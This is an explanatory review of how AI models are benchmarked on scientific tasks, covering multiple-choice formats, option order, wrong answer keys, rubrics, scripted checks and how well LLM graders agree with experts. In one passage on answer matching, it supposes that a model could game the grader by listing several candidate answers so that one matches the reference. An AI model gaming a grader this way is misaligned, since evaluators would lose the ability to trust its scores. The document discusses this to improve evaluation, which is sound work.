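Sehwag and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions are substantially easier than the other formats. The results in the first three columns are consistent with this, but much of the difference could come from lucky guesses. With three or four options and one correct answer, guessing scores between 25% and 33% on average, and the human experts scored 26.5%. Guessing gets almost nothing on free-form questions. A standard correction for guessing would lower Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice score to 15% or less, below its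 score for fully correct free-form answers.

Experts wrote up to ten criteria for each free answer, and in the last column an answer that meets only some of them can earn partial credit. By that measure, all three models and the humans did slightly or clearly better on free-form questions than on multiple choice. So which format looks easier depends partly on how strictly the evaluator marks the free answers. Scores in the numerical column similarly depend on how much error the evaluator allows. For the drifting device, the original paper reported no measurement error, so the question writers allowed a default of 0.8 decibels either side. A narrower range would have lowered scores for the same answers.

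The columns also contain different questions, so Sehwag and colleagues rewrote the multiple-choice questions as free-form ones and ran them again. Nearly every model scored noticeably lower on the same questions without the options. They take this as a sign that models recognise the outcome of an experiment better than they generate it. That may be so, but removing the options also removes the chance of picking the right one by luck, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

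### Moving the options around

If a model knows the answer, it shouldn't matter whether that answer is A or C. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tested this by rotating the options so that each one appeared in every position. They counted a question as flipped if the model didn't choose the same content every time. The results for 1,140 MMLU questions were:

| Model | Accuracy | Questions flipped | Right answers that another order would change (at least) |
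|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 13.9% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 15.5% of the questions wrong but changed its answer on 22.5% when the options were reordered, so it must have gotten at least 7.0% of the questions right in the original order that it would get wrong in another. The true shares are probably higher, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

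Flips don't necessarily distort the average, because a model may gain about as many correct answers as it loses. When Hanna and Feng told Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, it still flipped on 53% of questions, but its success rate, which had varied noticeably across the four positions, became almost equal. Reducing flips doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. GPT-4.1 mini flipped less often when it first wrote an answer without seeing the options and a language model then matched that answer to one of them, but its accuracy barely changed.

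An apparent preference for one position may have another cause. In one of Hanna and Feng's tests, GPT-4.1 mini rated each option on its own, so position could not affect its ratings. It still did worse on questions whose answer was D. Many of those answers were options like "all of the above", which make no sense without the other options. Without such questions, its accuracy for D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

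Option order affects newer models less, but it still changes their scores. *Medmarks* (2026) ran medical benchmarks once in their original order and twice with the options shuffled. Even frontier models' scores shifted, and smaller models' scores tended to shift more. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), which tested models on locating images, GPT-6 Luna scored 1.1 to 1.5 points higher with the options in their original order than with them shuffled. This could mean that it had memorised some of the questions, although open-weight models showed no such pattern. A difference of about a point matters little when models are 20 points apart, but it can decide a close ranking. Averaging scores over several orders reduces the problem but requires running the benchmark several times.

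### Wrong keys and scores near the ceiling

A wrong answer key does the most damage to the best models. Suppose that 5% of the keys in a four-option test are wrong. A model that truly knows 40% of the answers, and guesses evenly among the wrong options otherwise, would score

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × (0.60 / 3) = 39%.

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer scores 95%. A model that scores well above 95% has probably memorised some of the wrong keys.

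A question can also be misleading even when its answer key is correct. The entropy question with the unitless answer is about nitrogen doubling its volume in a reversible expansion. The key gives 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. When Chandak and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the question without options, it calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin, which is correct for the gas alone. Given the options, it made the same calculation and picked the nearest figure, 3.2. Both answers were marked wrong, mainly because the model interpreted "total change in entropy" as the change in the gas. Answer matching would not fix this, because it compares answers with the same key.

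These faults become important once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can barely separate them. On ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, Hanna and Feng measured 95.8% accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini and 94.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though neither was its developer's strongest model. The two models are 15 questions apart, while about 25 questions would be faulty at the 2.1% rejection rate from SciKnowEval's first expert review.

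Removing the options can keep an old benchmark useful for longer. When Chandak and colleagues switched GPQA-Diamond to free answers, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, and the best model they tested scored 60%. But they tested in mid-2025, and models have improved so much since then that much of that headroom has probably gone. Writing harder multiple-choice questions also works, as GPT-6-Astra's 53.7% on *FrontierMat* shows.

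### What multiple choice does well

Marking multiple-choice answers involves no judgement. Once a script has extracted the chosen letter, misinterpretation, length and a confident tone can't affect the mark. The same answers will also get the same marks in ten years, when a commercial grading model may no longer be available. A laboratory can keep a grading model available by storing a copy of a small open one such as Qwen3-4B.

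Because marking takes almost no effort, a benchmark can contain thousands of questions, which reduces sampling error. For a model with an accuracy around 70%, the 95% confidence interval is roughly ±6 percentage points with 200 questions, ±3 with 1,000 and ±1 with 10,000. These figures assume that the questions are independent, but five questions from the same review article are not, so the real interval for a large machine-written set is wider.

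Good questions are still expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of expert time on their 405 tasks, or about $830 and 18 hours each. For Chandak and colleagues, answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options. The models typically solved the problem first, compared their result with the options and started again if none fitted. With a small matching grader, answer matching could cost less overall.

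### How far answer matching can replace it

Many existing questions are too broad for answer matching. For example, "Which of the following is correct?" cannot be answered without the options. When Chandak and colleagues had a language model remove such questions from MMLU-Pro, about 5,500 of the 12,000 remained, and the human markers later rejected more than a third of a sample of those. The remaining questions over-represented subjects with numerical answers, such as physics and engineering, and under-represented law, history and psychology.

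Someone evaluating a model for chemistry might not mind that shift but would mind having fewer questions. Going from 198 questions to 126 on GPQA-Diamond widens the confidence interval for a model scoring near 70% from about 6.4 points on either side to 8.

A model could also learn to exploit the grader. Chandak and colleagues instruct the grader not to judge correctness, and to accept a response with extra possible answers as long as it covers everything in the reference. A model that listed five plausible compounds might therefore get credit for the one that matched. They did not test this kind of gaming, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice accuracy, so that a high score on answer matching alone would arouse suspicion.

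The more basic difficulty is that some questions have many correct answers. Chandak and colleagues give "Generate an odd number" as an example of a task that is easy to check. But if the reference answer is 7, a grader that only matches answers to the reference must reject 9. Adding more reference answers wouldn't fix this, because there are infinitely many odd numbers.

Design tasks can have many correct answers, as the alginate recipes showed. The more correct answers a task has, the easier it is to produce one, but the less likely that answer is to match a particular reference, so the score can fall as the task gets easier. Chandak and colleagues accept this limit, and their results cover only questions with a single correct answer.

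For some design tasks, such as proposing a material with a certain band gap, an evaluator can test the relevant property directly, without comparing the answer to a reference. Written procedures can rarely be tested this way without laboratory work, so benchmark designers use rubrics.

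## How are written procedures and proposed materials graded?

Chemists make many ceramics by mixing powders and heating them in a furnace. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?*, van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026) tried to make each of eight oxides with 30 different firing programmes. The ingredients for each oxide stayed the same, but the purity of the product varied widely, in one case from 0% to 92%. Two of the oxides formed only at high temperatures, one formed only at low temperatures, and four formed across the whole range.

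As with the alginate gels, more than one recipe can succeed, but a recipe with all the right ingredients can fail because of one wrong temperature. As van Tilborg and colleagues point out, published recipes rarely state the product's purity and almost never describe failed attempts, so they don't show which changes to a recipe matter. Three of the eight oxides had no published recipe because nobody had reported making them.

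Proposals for improving a material raise the same difficulty. *Matter to Mechanism* (Sourav, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,645 problems from materials papers. In one, a battery electrode loses capacity. The paper's remedy was to add fluorine, grind the particles smaller and coat them with carbon, but other remedies might work too. Sourav and colleagues therefore score a proposal mainly on whether it addresses the stated problem through a specific and plausible mechanism, rather than on whether it matches the paper's remedy.

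### Points for each requirement

Rubrics can accept answers that look quite different, provided they meet the same requirements. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues), published by OpenAI in June 2026, uses rubrics to grade answers to 750 life-science tasks. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks also wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. A grader marks each criterion separately, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. An answer passes if it scores at least 70%.

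The paper's main example provides measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumour. The model must sort the measured spots into four groups, identify the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising targets for a drug. It must also give statistics for the targets it recommends. The printed rubric works out as follows:

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
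| Identifies the cell types and notes that no group is mainly immune cells | 30 |
| Names five possible targets (3 points each) | 15 |
| Gives the statistics for one of them, F3 | 6 |
| Recommends the targets NECTIN4 and HER3 (5 points each) | 10 |
| Names a suitable drug for each of these two (6 points each) | 12 |
| Warns that another class of drug may not work well | 3 |
| Total | 76 |

The paper does not give the criteria for the other four targets' statistics. If those criteria are worth 6 points per target, as they are for F3, the full rubric has 100 points.

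Suppose a model discusses only NECTIN4, which the task allows, and gets everything about it right. It would earn 30 points for the cell types, 9 for the target and its statistics, 11 for the recommendation and drug, and 3 for the warning. The total is 53, which is a failing score. A model that discussed both NECTIN4 and HER3 would get 73 and narrowly pass. The missing points are for targets that the task didn't require the model to mention. Liu and colleagues had reviewers check that rubrics didn't add requirements missing from the question, but this example suggests that some remained.

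Rubrics can also be too forgiving. Another example asks for a plan to join three pieces of DNA and insert them into a carrier by Golden Gate cloning. In this method, an enzyme leaves a short single-stranded end on each piece, and only matching ends join reliably. The model has to design six primers, short strands used to copy the pieces and give them the right ends. Including items that the paper omits for brevity, the rubric has 100 points, with 6 for each primer's end. A plan with one wrong end could score 94, although the pieces would probably not assemble. A plan with five wrong ends could score exactly 70 and still pass if everything else was right.

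An answer's conclusion may also carry little weight. One task asks whether a mouse study provides enough evidence for an Alzheimer's disease treatment. The correct verdict, that it doesn't, earns 5 of the 72 points, and the rest are for identifying the study's limitations.

### Partial credit and pass rates

Liu and colleagues tested five models:

| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
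| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

The two columns differ because a pass rate gives no credit for scores below the passing threshold. A model that scored 65% on every task would have an average of 65% and a pass rate of zero.

Many of GPT-Rosalind's failing answers were partly right. Its overall average was 57.6% and its passing answers scored between 70% and 100%, so its failing answers must have averaged between 34% and 51%. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average, but fewer than 20% of its attempts passed. Liu and colleagues suggest that these partly right answers miss a constraint, use the wrong evidence or leave a calculation unfinished.

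The choice of measure also affects how far apart the models seem. GPT-Rosalind's average is 1.4 times Grok 4.3's, but its pass rate is 2.8 times as high.

Average scores suit a researcher who plans to check and correct the answer. Pass rates are more relevant to someone who will follow a procedure as written, but only if answers become usable at around 70%. Liu and colleagues give no reason for choosing that threshold, and the cloning example shows that an unusable answer could score far above it.

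It's also unclear how accurate the grading was. The paper describes a check in which experts regraded a sample of answers, but it doesn't include the promised correlations, average errors or rates of agreement on passes and fails. It also doesn't name the grader. It does report that 453 outside experts reviewed the tasks, with at least 96% agreement on each of four measures of quality. This is good evidence for the quality of the tasks, but it doesn't show whether the grades were accurate.

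### Rubrics based on real changes

For *BenchBench-Protocol*, published in August 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues compared 96 published protocols with versions on Benchling, an online platform for laboratory work, that scientists had adapted for their own experiments. The benchmark's 149 tasks and their rubrics come from the differences, which show what a scientist changed and which later steps had to change as a result. This makes the tasks realistic, though one scientist's adaptation isn't necessarily the only good one.

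GPT-5.6 Terra graded each criterion separately in this evaluation. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), which tested graders on research and coding tasks, found that grading several criteria at once is cheaper but less accurate. It also found that even advanced models made a substantial number of errors on detailed criteria.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. These averages include zeros for refusals and badly formatted replies, which made up 12.1% of GLM 5.2's attempts and 4.2% of Kimi K3's. Counting only valid replies would raise GLM 5.2 from 36.9% to 42.0%, and from eighth place to fifth. Kimi K3 would rise from 45.7% to 47.7% and overtake GPT-5.6 Sol for second place. A developer who can fix formatting problems might prefer the scores that count only valid replies.

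Using one grader throughout holds every model to the same standard, but the results depend on the grader. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 tasks, its own lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 7.4 points to 10.7, and two pairs of lower-ranked models swapped places.

### Scoring a procedure by its structure

*Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-Experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-Based Reward Mechanism* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciRecipe, a dataset of about 12,000 biology protocols, and SCORE, a scoring method that does not use a grader. The model must write each step in a fixed form that gives one action, the objects it applies to and any parameters, such as "centrifuge", "lysate" and "5 min, 4 °C". If the format is correct and these entries match the model's prose version, a script compares them with a reference procedure.

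It starts with the number of steps. If the answer has *d* steps more or fewer than the reference, it scores

cos(π*d* / 2*M*),

where *M* is 60% of the number of reference steps, rounded down. With a ten-step reference, *M* is 6, so a difference of two steps scores 0.87 and a difference of six scores 0. Very wordy steps lower the result.

The next check is the order of the actions. An answer may skip or add steps, but it scores zero if it changes the order. Sun and colleagues also describe a more lenient measure, which takes the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. Their example has four steps: harvest the cells, lyse them (break them open), centrifuge the mixture and quantify the protein.

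| Answer | Strict order | Gentler measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest, lyse, quantify | 1 | 0.75 |
| Harvest, centrifuge, lyse, quantify | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lyse, harvest, quantify, centrifuge | 0 | 0.50 |

The strict rule correctly gives zero for centrifuging cells before breaking them open, which ruins this procedure. But it would also give zero for swapping two steps whose order doesn't matter.

For content, the script matches the actions to those in the reference and measures how much their objects and parameters overlap. Parameters count half as much as objects, and actions far from their position in the reference score lower. The final score is the step-count score times the sum of the order and content scores, so its maximum is 1 × (1 + 1.5) = 2.5.

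A wrong quantity therefore lowers the score only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to scale a gel recipe down to a fifth of its size. The answer should contain 0.5 microlitres of TEMED, a chemical that makes the gel set, but GPT-4o gave 5. In a four-step procedure that was otherwise perfect, the parameters of one step would contribute 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 to the total, so the tenfold error would reduce the score by at most 5% of the maximum.

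The results also raise doubts about the step count. GPT-5 averaged 32.8% across nine measures of structure and wording, below GPT-4o's 48.4%. It matched the reference's number of steps on only 19% of tasks, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. Sun and colleagues say that reasoning models often wrote overly complex procedures, which may be true, but useful extra detail would lower the step-count score in the same way. Their own model, Thoth, which was trained with SCORE as its reward, came first with 52.1%.

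Three experienced laboratory researchers rated some of the procedures, and their ratings agreed well with SCORE (kappa 0.77 for Thoth's procedures). SCORE was also good at separating procedures with a serious error from sound ones. But the procedures came from Thoth and its smaller version, so these results don't show whether SCORE is fair to models that write in a different style.

### Comparing a model's judgement with real experiments

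Rubrics and SCORE assess the text of a procedure and can't confirm that the procedure works. The furnace experiments are a rare test of whether a language model can predict whether a procedure will work. Van Tilborg and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Sol two recipes for the same oxide and asked which would give the purer product. They asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time.

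GPT-5.6 Sol was right 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 78% on four known oxides and 62% on the three that nobody had reported before, although with so few materials the difference could be due to chance. On one of the new oxides it scored 45%, worse than guessing.

The team then hid parts of the recipes. Hiding the names of the oxide and its ingredients lowered accuracy only to 68%, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by about 14 points. When two recipes had different peak temperatures, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the hotter one 72% of the time. It seems to have relied largely on the rule of thumb that hotter is better, which works for most of these oxides.

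A simple formula based on temperature and heating time did almost as well as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated search for good recipes. The formula's order for trying recipes scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol's and about 0.5 for a random order. A model that grades unfamiliar procedures without a reference may use similar shortcuts, and could then mark down a working recipe for being unusual.

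### What a script can compute

Some properties of a proposed material or molecule can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. A molecule with five ordinary bonds to one carbon atom is almost certainly wrong, and a database such as PubChem can confirm the formula of a known compound. For crystals, researchers use a series of increasingly demanding checks.

The simplest checks for proposed materials cover structure and composition. One project in *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a materials and chemistry hackathon, required atoms to be at least 0.5 ångströms apart and the charges in the formula to balance. NaCl meets the charge requirement because sodium's +1 cancels chlorine's −1, but NaCl₂ doesn't. Of 1,000 generated crystals, 95% passed the structure check and 85% passed the composition check.

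Checking a crystal's stability requires more calculation. A program estimates the crystal's energy and compares it with the convex hull, the lowest energy that known compounds could reach with the same mix of elements. A crystal with energy far above the hull could release energy by breaking down into other compounds, so it is less likely to last.

Researchers disagree about how far above the hull a crystal can lie and still count as stable. *A Chemically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Generative Models in Materials Discovery* (2026) describes a strict limit of zero and a looser one of 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom, which allows for real crystals that lie slightly above the hull. *Generative Discovery of Magnetic Insulators under Competing Physical Constraints* (2026) uses 0.05 eV per atom. A crystal at 0.07 would therefore count as stable under the 0.1 limit but not under the 0.05 limit.

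A final check compares the predicted property with the request. *Property-Guided Diffusion for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (2026) requires a hardness of at least 10 gigapascals in one of its tasks. A candidate must also have a plausible composition, differ from known materials and from the other candidates, lie close to the hull, and keep its structure when its atoms vibrate. It succeeds only if it passes every check, so a good score on one requirement can't make up for failing another, as it could under a rubric.

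A candidate can pass one of these checks and fail another. In *LLEMA* (2025), a set of 14 materials-design tasks, older generative models often proposed crystals that were valid but unstable. Checks like these would suit SciKnowEval's band-gap task.

### Computed checks compared with model graders

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge. They gave four models more than 500 prompts about chemicals and materials, then used both methods to look for errors in the answers. The checker, which compared claims with databases and physical laws, found the most errors where it could reliably extract the claim from the text. The judge was precise where extraction was difficult, but it could invent facts just as the tested models did.

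Extraction was the checker's main weakness. In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 got about half of its molecular formulas wrong. The checker missed almost all of these errors while the model was answering, because it couldn't read the subscript characters in the formulas.

*ARIA* (2026) used language-model judges and rule-based checks to evaluate a system for materials research. Four judges preferred the system's answers to a baseline model's in 119 of 120 comparisons, but their votes do not show how large the differences were or where they lay. On the rule-based checks, the baseline already scored 0.98 for physically plausible conditions, which left little room for improvement. The clearest difference was in including all the main stages of a synthesis, where the system scored 0.78 and the baseline 0.49.

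Rule-based checks make mistakes too. In *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) had people review the errors their checks reported. The reviewers confirmed 95% of the reported errors about stability, 95% about the type of band gap and 92% about magnetism. For X-ray diffraction they confirmed only 77%, mainly because many of the model's readings were just outside the permitted margin. Kurban and colleagues also found that their magnetism check had mishandled 82 of 3,000 materials because it treated values very close to zero as different from zero. They could find and fix that fault in the code, which is much harder to do with faults in a language model's grading.

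### When the prediction is wrong

The reliability of a computed check depends on the accuracy of the calculation behind it. Polat and colleagues first compared the models' band gaps with values from a standard quantum-mechanical method, which are typically 1 to 2 eV below the measured ones. The checker reported 116 errors, but in 107 of these the model had given a correct experimental value. They then accepted either value. A benchmark that asks for a band gap should therefore specify whether the answer should be the calculated or the measured one.

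Energies have smaller errors, but the limits for stability are also small. Polat and colleagues found that calculated and measured formation energies differed by 0.11 eV per atom on average, about the same as the stability tolerance of 0.1. Some of this error cancels when a program compares similar compounds, but the program could still misclassify a crystal near the limit.

To save time, many benchmarks use machine-learning models to predict properties instead of running the full calculation. This adds error, which may be larger for materials unlike those in the training data. LLEMA combines such predictions with database values. *EvoSCM* (2026), which uses the same tasks, warns against treating the results as measurements or as proof that anyone could make the material.

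*From Blind Guess to Informed Judgment* (2026) argues that accurate predictions of a material's properties don't reliably indicate whether someone can make it. In the furnace experiments, two of the new oxides never exceeded 41% and 27% purity under any of the 30 firing programmes. *Coupling Language Models with Physics-based Simulation for Synthesis of Inorganic Materials* (2026) tests synthesis plans in a simple simulation, which could eventually help, but the paper describes the work as early-stage.

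### What needs judgement

The most sensible approach is to split an open task into parts and use a script wherever the answer is a number, a formula or a required item:

| Part of the answer | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Quantities, units and ratios | Script |
| Required materials and steps | Script if the answer has a fixed format, otherwise a grader with a rubric |
| Order of steps | Script, once an expert has listed which steps depend on others |
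| Charge balance, predicted stability and predicted properties | Script, within the error of the prediction |
| Whether an omission or substitution matters | Expert, or a grader that experts have tested |
| Quality of the explanation and caveats | Expert, or a grader that experts have tested |
| Whether an unfamiliar method would work | Expert opinion at first, then an experiment |

For the alginate gel, a script could calculate the ratio of GDL to carbonate and check that the GDL goes in last, but it couldn't determine whether an hour on a roller mixer is an acceptable substitute for a vacuum.

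Experts also have to decide which mistakes should fail an answer outright, because when points are simply added up, the rest of the answer can make up for any mistake. In the cloning task, an expert could mark the six DNA ends as essential. A script could then compare them with the correct sequences and fail any plan that got one wrong, whatever its total score.

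## How closely do graders agree with scientific experts?

Experts can't mark every answer in a large benchmark, so a careful team has them mark a sample and compares their marks with the grader's. This comparison is easy to confuse with checking whether a grader gives the same answer the same score twice, or whether different graders agree on the score. Neither of those checks shows that the scores are right, because a grader can repeat its own mistakes and other graders can make the same ones.

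### Agreement with itself and with other graders

LongJudgeBench, a June 2026 benchmark of graders on long answers by Chen and colleagues, tested consistency by asking each grader which of two answers was better, then swapping their order and asking again. For clinical research reviews, the share of pairs that received contradictory verdicts ranged from 21% for Qwen3-32B (with its reasoning mode off) to 56% for GPT-5.2. Choosing at random would give 50%. For creative writing, the share ranged from 11% for Kimi K2.6 to 79% for GPT-4o-mini.

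Swapping the order of the two answers is a stricter test of a grader's consistency than repeating the same prompt. A grader that always chose the first answer would give the same result on every repeat, but would pick a different answer in every pair once the order was swapped.

Different graders can also have very different standards. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), three models marked the same answers to university computer science exams. When given only the question, the answer and the maximum score, Mixtral gave full marks to 68% of the answers, Llama 3 to 19% and GPT-4V to 15%. Those models are old, but the two newer graders in BenchBench-Protocol also differed in strictness.

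### Accurate totals and inaccurate marks

*SciEx* is an early benchmark with thorough expert grading. Its 154 questions come from ten exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany and include mathematical proofs, database queries and questions about images. Seven models answered the questions. The lecturers, most of whom had written the questions, marked the answers as they would a student's, without seeing the models' names.

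GPT-4V was the best grader. Its exam totals had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers' totals, but the correlation for single text questions was only 0.73, even when it was given reference answers and worked examples. This means its marks on those questions account for only about half of the variation in the lecturers' marks. The totals agree more closely because an exam has about 15 questions, and a generous mark on one can offset a harsh mark on another.

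The models also differed greatly in ability, which makes it easier for a grader to put them in roughly the right order:

| Model taking the exams | Lecturers' average | GPT-4V's average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4V | 58.2% | 56.2% |
| Mixtral | 41.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 42.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 24.6% |
| Llava | 21.5% | 24.2% |

The correlation between these two columns is 0.97, but GPT-4V overrated Qwen by 6.6 points and underrated Mixtral by 2.9, which put them in the wrong order. A benchmark whose models all scored between 55% and 60% would need a much more accurate grader. Correlation also doesn't measure strictness, so a grader that gave every answer half the lecturer's mark would have a correlation of 1.

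### What a small average difference can hide

In *LabCompiler* (October 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared averages instead of correlations. Their system repairs faulty biology protocols and turns them into instructions for laboratory machines and people. A faulty protocol might say to incubate a sample at 4 °C instead of 37 °C, or omit a necessary step. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each marked every repair 0, 1 or 2, and the team averaged the two marks and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100.

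Eight biologists, each with three to five years of relevant experience, rescored 30% of the responses. Two of them marked each response independently, using the graders' rubric, without knowing which model had written it or what marks the graders had given. The audit covered protocol repair and three measures of how faithfully the system translated protocols. Across these tasks, the difference between the experts' aggregate scores and the graders' ranged from −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points.

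The design is good, but these differences are weak evidence of accuracy on single responses. Suppose that experts give 40 repairs a 2, 20 repairs a 1 and 40 repairs a 0, for a rescaled average of 50. A grader gives full marks to 15 of the failed repairs and zero to 15 of the perfect ones, and agrees with the experts on the rest. Its average is also 50, though it is completely wrong about 30 of the 100 repairs.

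Large samples make such errors harder to notice. The main test had 2,000 faulty protocols, so a 30% sample is 600 repairs per system. If a grader's errors on single repairs had a standard deviation of 40 points and were equally likely in either direction, its average over 600 repairs would typically be wrong by only

40 / √600 ≈ 1.6 points.

The published differences could therefore come from either an excellent grader or a poor one. Li and colleagues could settle this from the marks they already have, by reporting how often the experts and graders gave a response the same mark and how often the two experts agreed with each other.

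The audit is more useful for judging differences between systems. The basic version of LabCompiler scored 46.9 on repairs, 1.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. This lead is smaller than the largest gap between experts and graders, and the audit doesn't show whether that gap was the same for every system. The version with a memory of past repairs scored 54.0, a lead too large to be explained by an error of one or two points.

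### Would another expert have done better?

*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether models can replicate AI research papers, using rubrics that break each replication into many small pass-or-fail items. It checked its graders against hand-marked attempts to replicate five papers, treating the human marks as correct. The most cost-effective grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83 at a cost of $66 per paper. If its precision and recall were both 0.83, about one in six of the passes it awarded would be wrong, and it would miss about one in six of the items that deserved a pass. Two human markers might also disagree on some items, so the grader's score needs to be compared with human agreement, which the F1 doesn't measure.

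OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' grading on HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of health conversations. According to *Medmarks*, 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's rubrics, which have 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about whether answers met the criteria roughly as well as physicians agreed with each other, and on most topics it did better than the median physician.

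Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test of whether a grader can replace a human. At least three people must mark a shared set of answers, and 50 to 100 answers are often enough. The test then works as follows:

1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each answer, check whether the grader's mark or that expert's mark is closer to the marks of the remaining experts. A tie counts in favour of both.
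3. Calculate the share of answers on which the grader was at least as close, and the same share for the expert.
4. The grader beats the expert if its share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, because expert marking costs so much more.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

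Suppose the experts and the grader mark 200 gel procedures. The grader is closer on 40, the expert is closer on 50, and they tie on 110. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 150/200 = 0.75 and the expert's is 160/200 = 0.80. The grader's share must be significantly above 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, and with 200 answers it is, so the grader counts as beating the expert even though the expert was closer more often. Passing means that the grader is good enough to justify the saving, which is a lower standard than being as good as an expert.

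Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. On two of the three datasets that experts had marked, no model passed with a plain prompt. When the prompt included four marked examples, two models passed on one of those two datasets, a set of summaries. Results also varied within a task. On photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape, such as an irregular border. A team that tests its grader only on the overall score could miss a criterion on which the grader fails.

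### The replacement test in biology

Yang, Wang and colleagues used this test in March 2026 in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026). They rebuild their benchmark every month from the abstracts of new biology papers, so that models are unlikely to have seen the findings in training. One question is how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the finding in the abstract.

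Three biologists marked answers on the same basis. Their agreement with each other was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure. The grader passed, with a winning rate (the share of experts it beat) of 0.90. On average, for 82% of answers, the grader's mark was at least as close to the other experts' marks as the excluded expert's mark was.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how they got a winning rate of 0.90. With three experts, a single test can only give 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, depending on how many of them the grader beats, so the 0.90 is presumably an average over several tests.

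This is still better evidence than most scientific benchmarks have for their graders. But the biologists and the grader both judged only how well an answer matched the reference. Some answers scored poorly because they gave a textbook mechanism instead of the paper's specific finding, and Yang and colleagues describe such answers as broadly plausible. The experts' agreement with the grader doesn't show whether those mechanisms were wrong.

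### A newer version of the test

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) compares a grader with human experts without requiring the same experts to mark every answer, which is often impractical. It repeatedly draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the grader passes if the test shows that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For example, if the humans' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement must then stay below 0.44, so agreement must stay above 0.56.

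Across 18 models and 20 datasets, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when Omar and colleagues tried up to five prompting methods for each combination and counted the best, though this gives a grader more chances to pass by luck. The task made a large difference. Every text model passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the humans' agreement was 0.90 and even the best grader lowered it to 0.61. The datasets are mostly everyday text, pictures and recordings, so these pass rates are only a rough guide to how graders would do on laboratory procedures.

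One set of images has known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical human passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The test is unreliable on tasks where the humans barely agree with each other. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Anyone who reports a pass on a benchmark should therefore report the experts' agreement too.

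### Grading long answers

Scientific reports and reviews are much longer than exam answers. The texts in LongJudgeBench average about 9,200 tokens (words or parts of words). They include research reports, computer science surveys, clinical reviews and long solutions to problems. Chen and colleagues compared graders' judgments with human scores, rankings and preferences. They measured accuracy mainly as the share of pairs of texts that a grader put in the same order as the humans did.

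The best combination of model and prompt, Qwen3-Max with reference material, was right 67% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56%, and guessing between two texts would give about 50%.

Some of these figures are less alarming when compared with how often experts agree with each other. On one set of research reports, three experts agreed with each other 68% of the time, and graders with a rubric matched the experts' average score 71% of the time. This suggests that the graders were close to the highest agreement possible on that task, but not that they were better than the experts, because an average of three experts is easier to match than one expert. On the clinical reviews, eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology judged which review had more insight, and the graders agreed with them 50% of the time on average.

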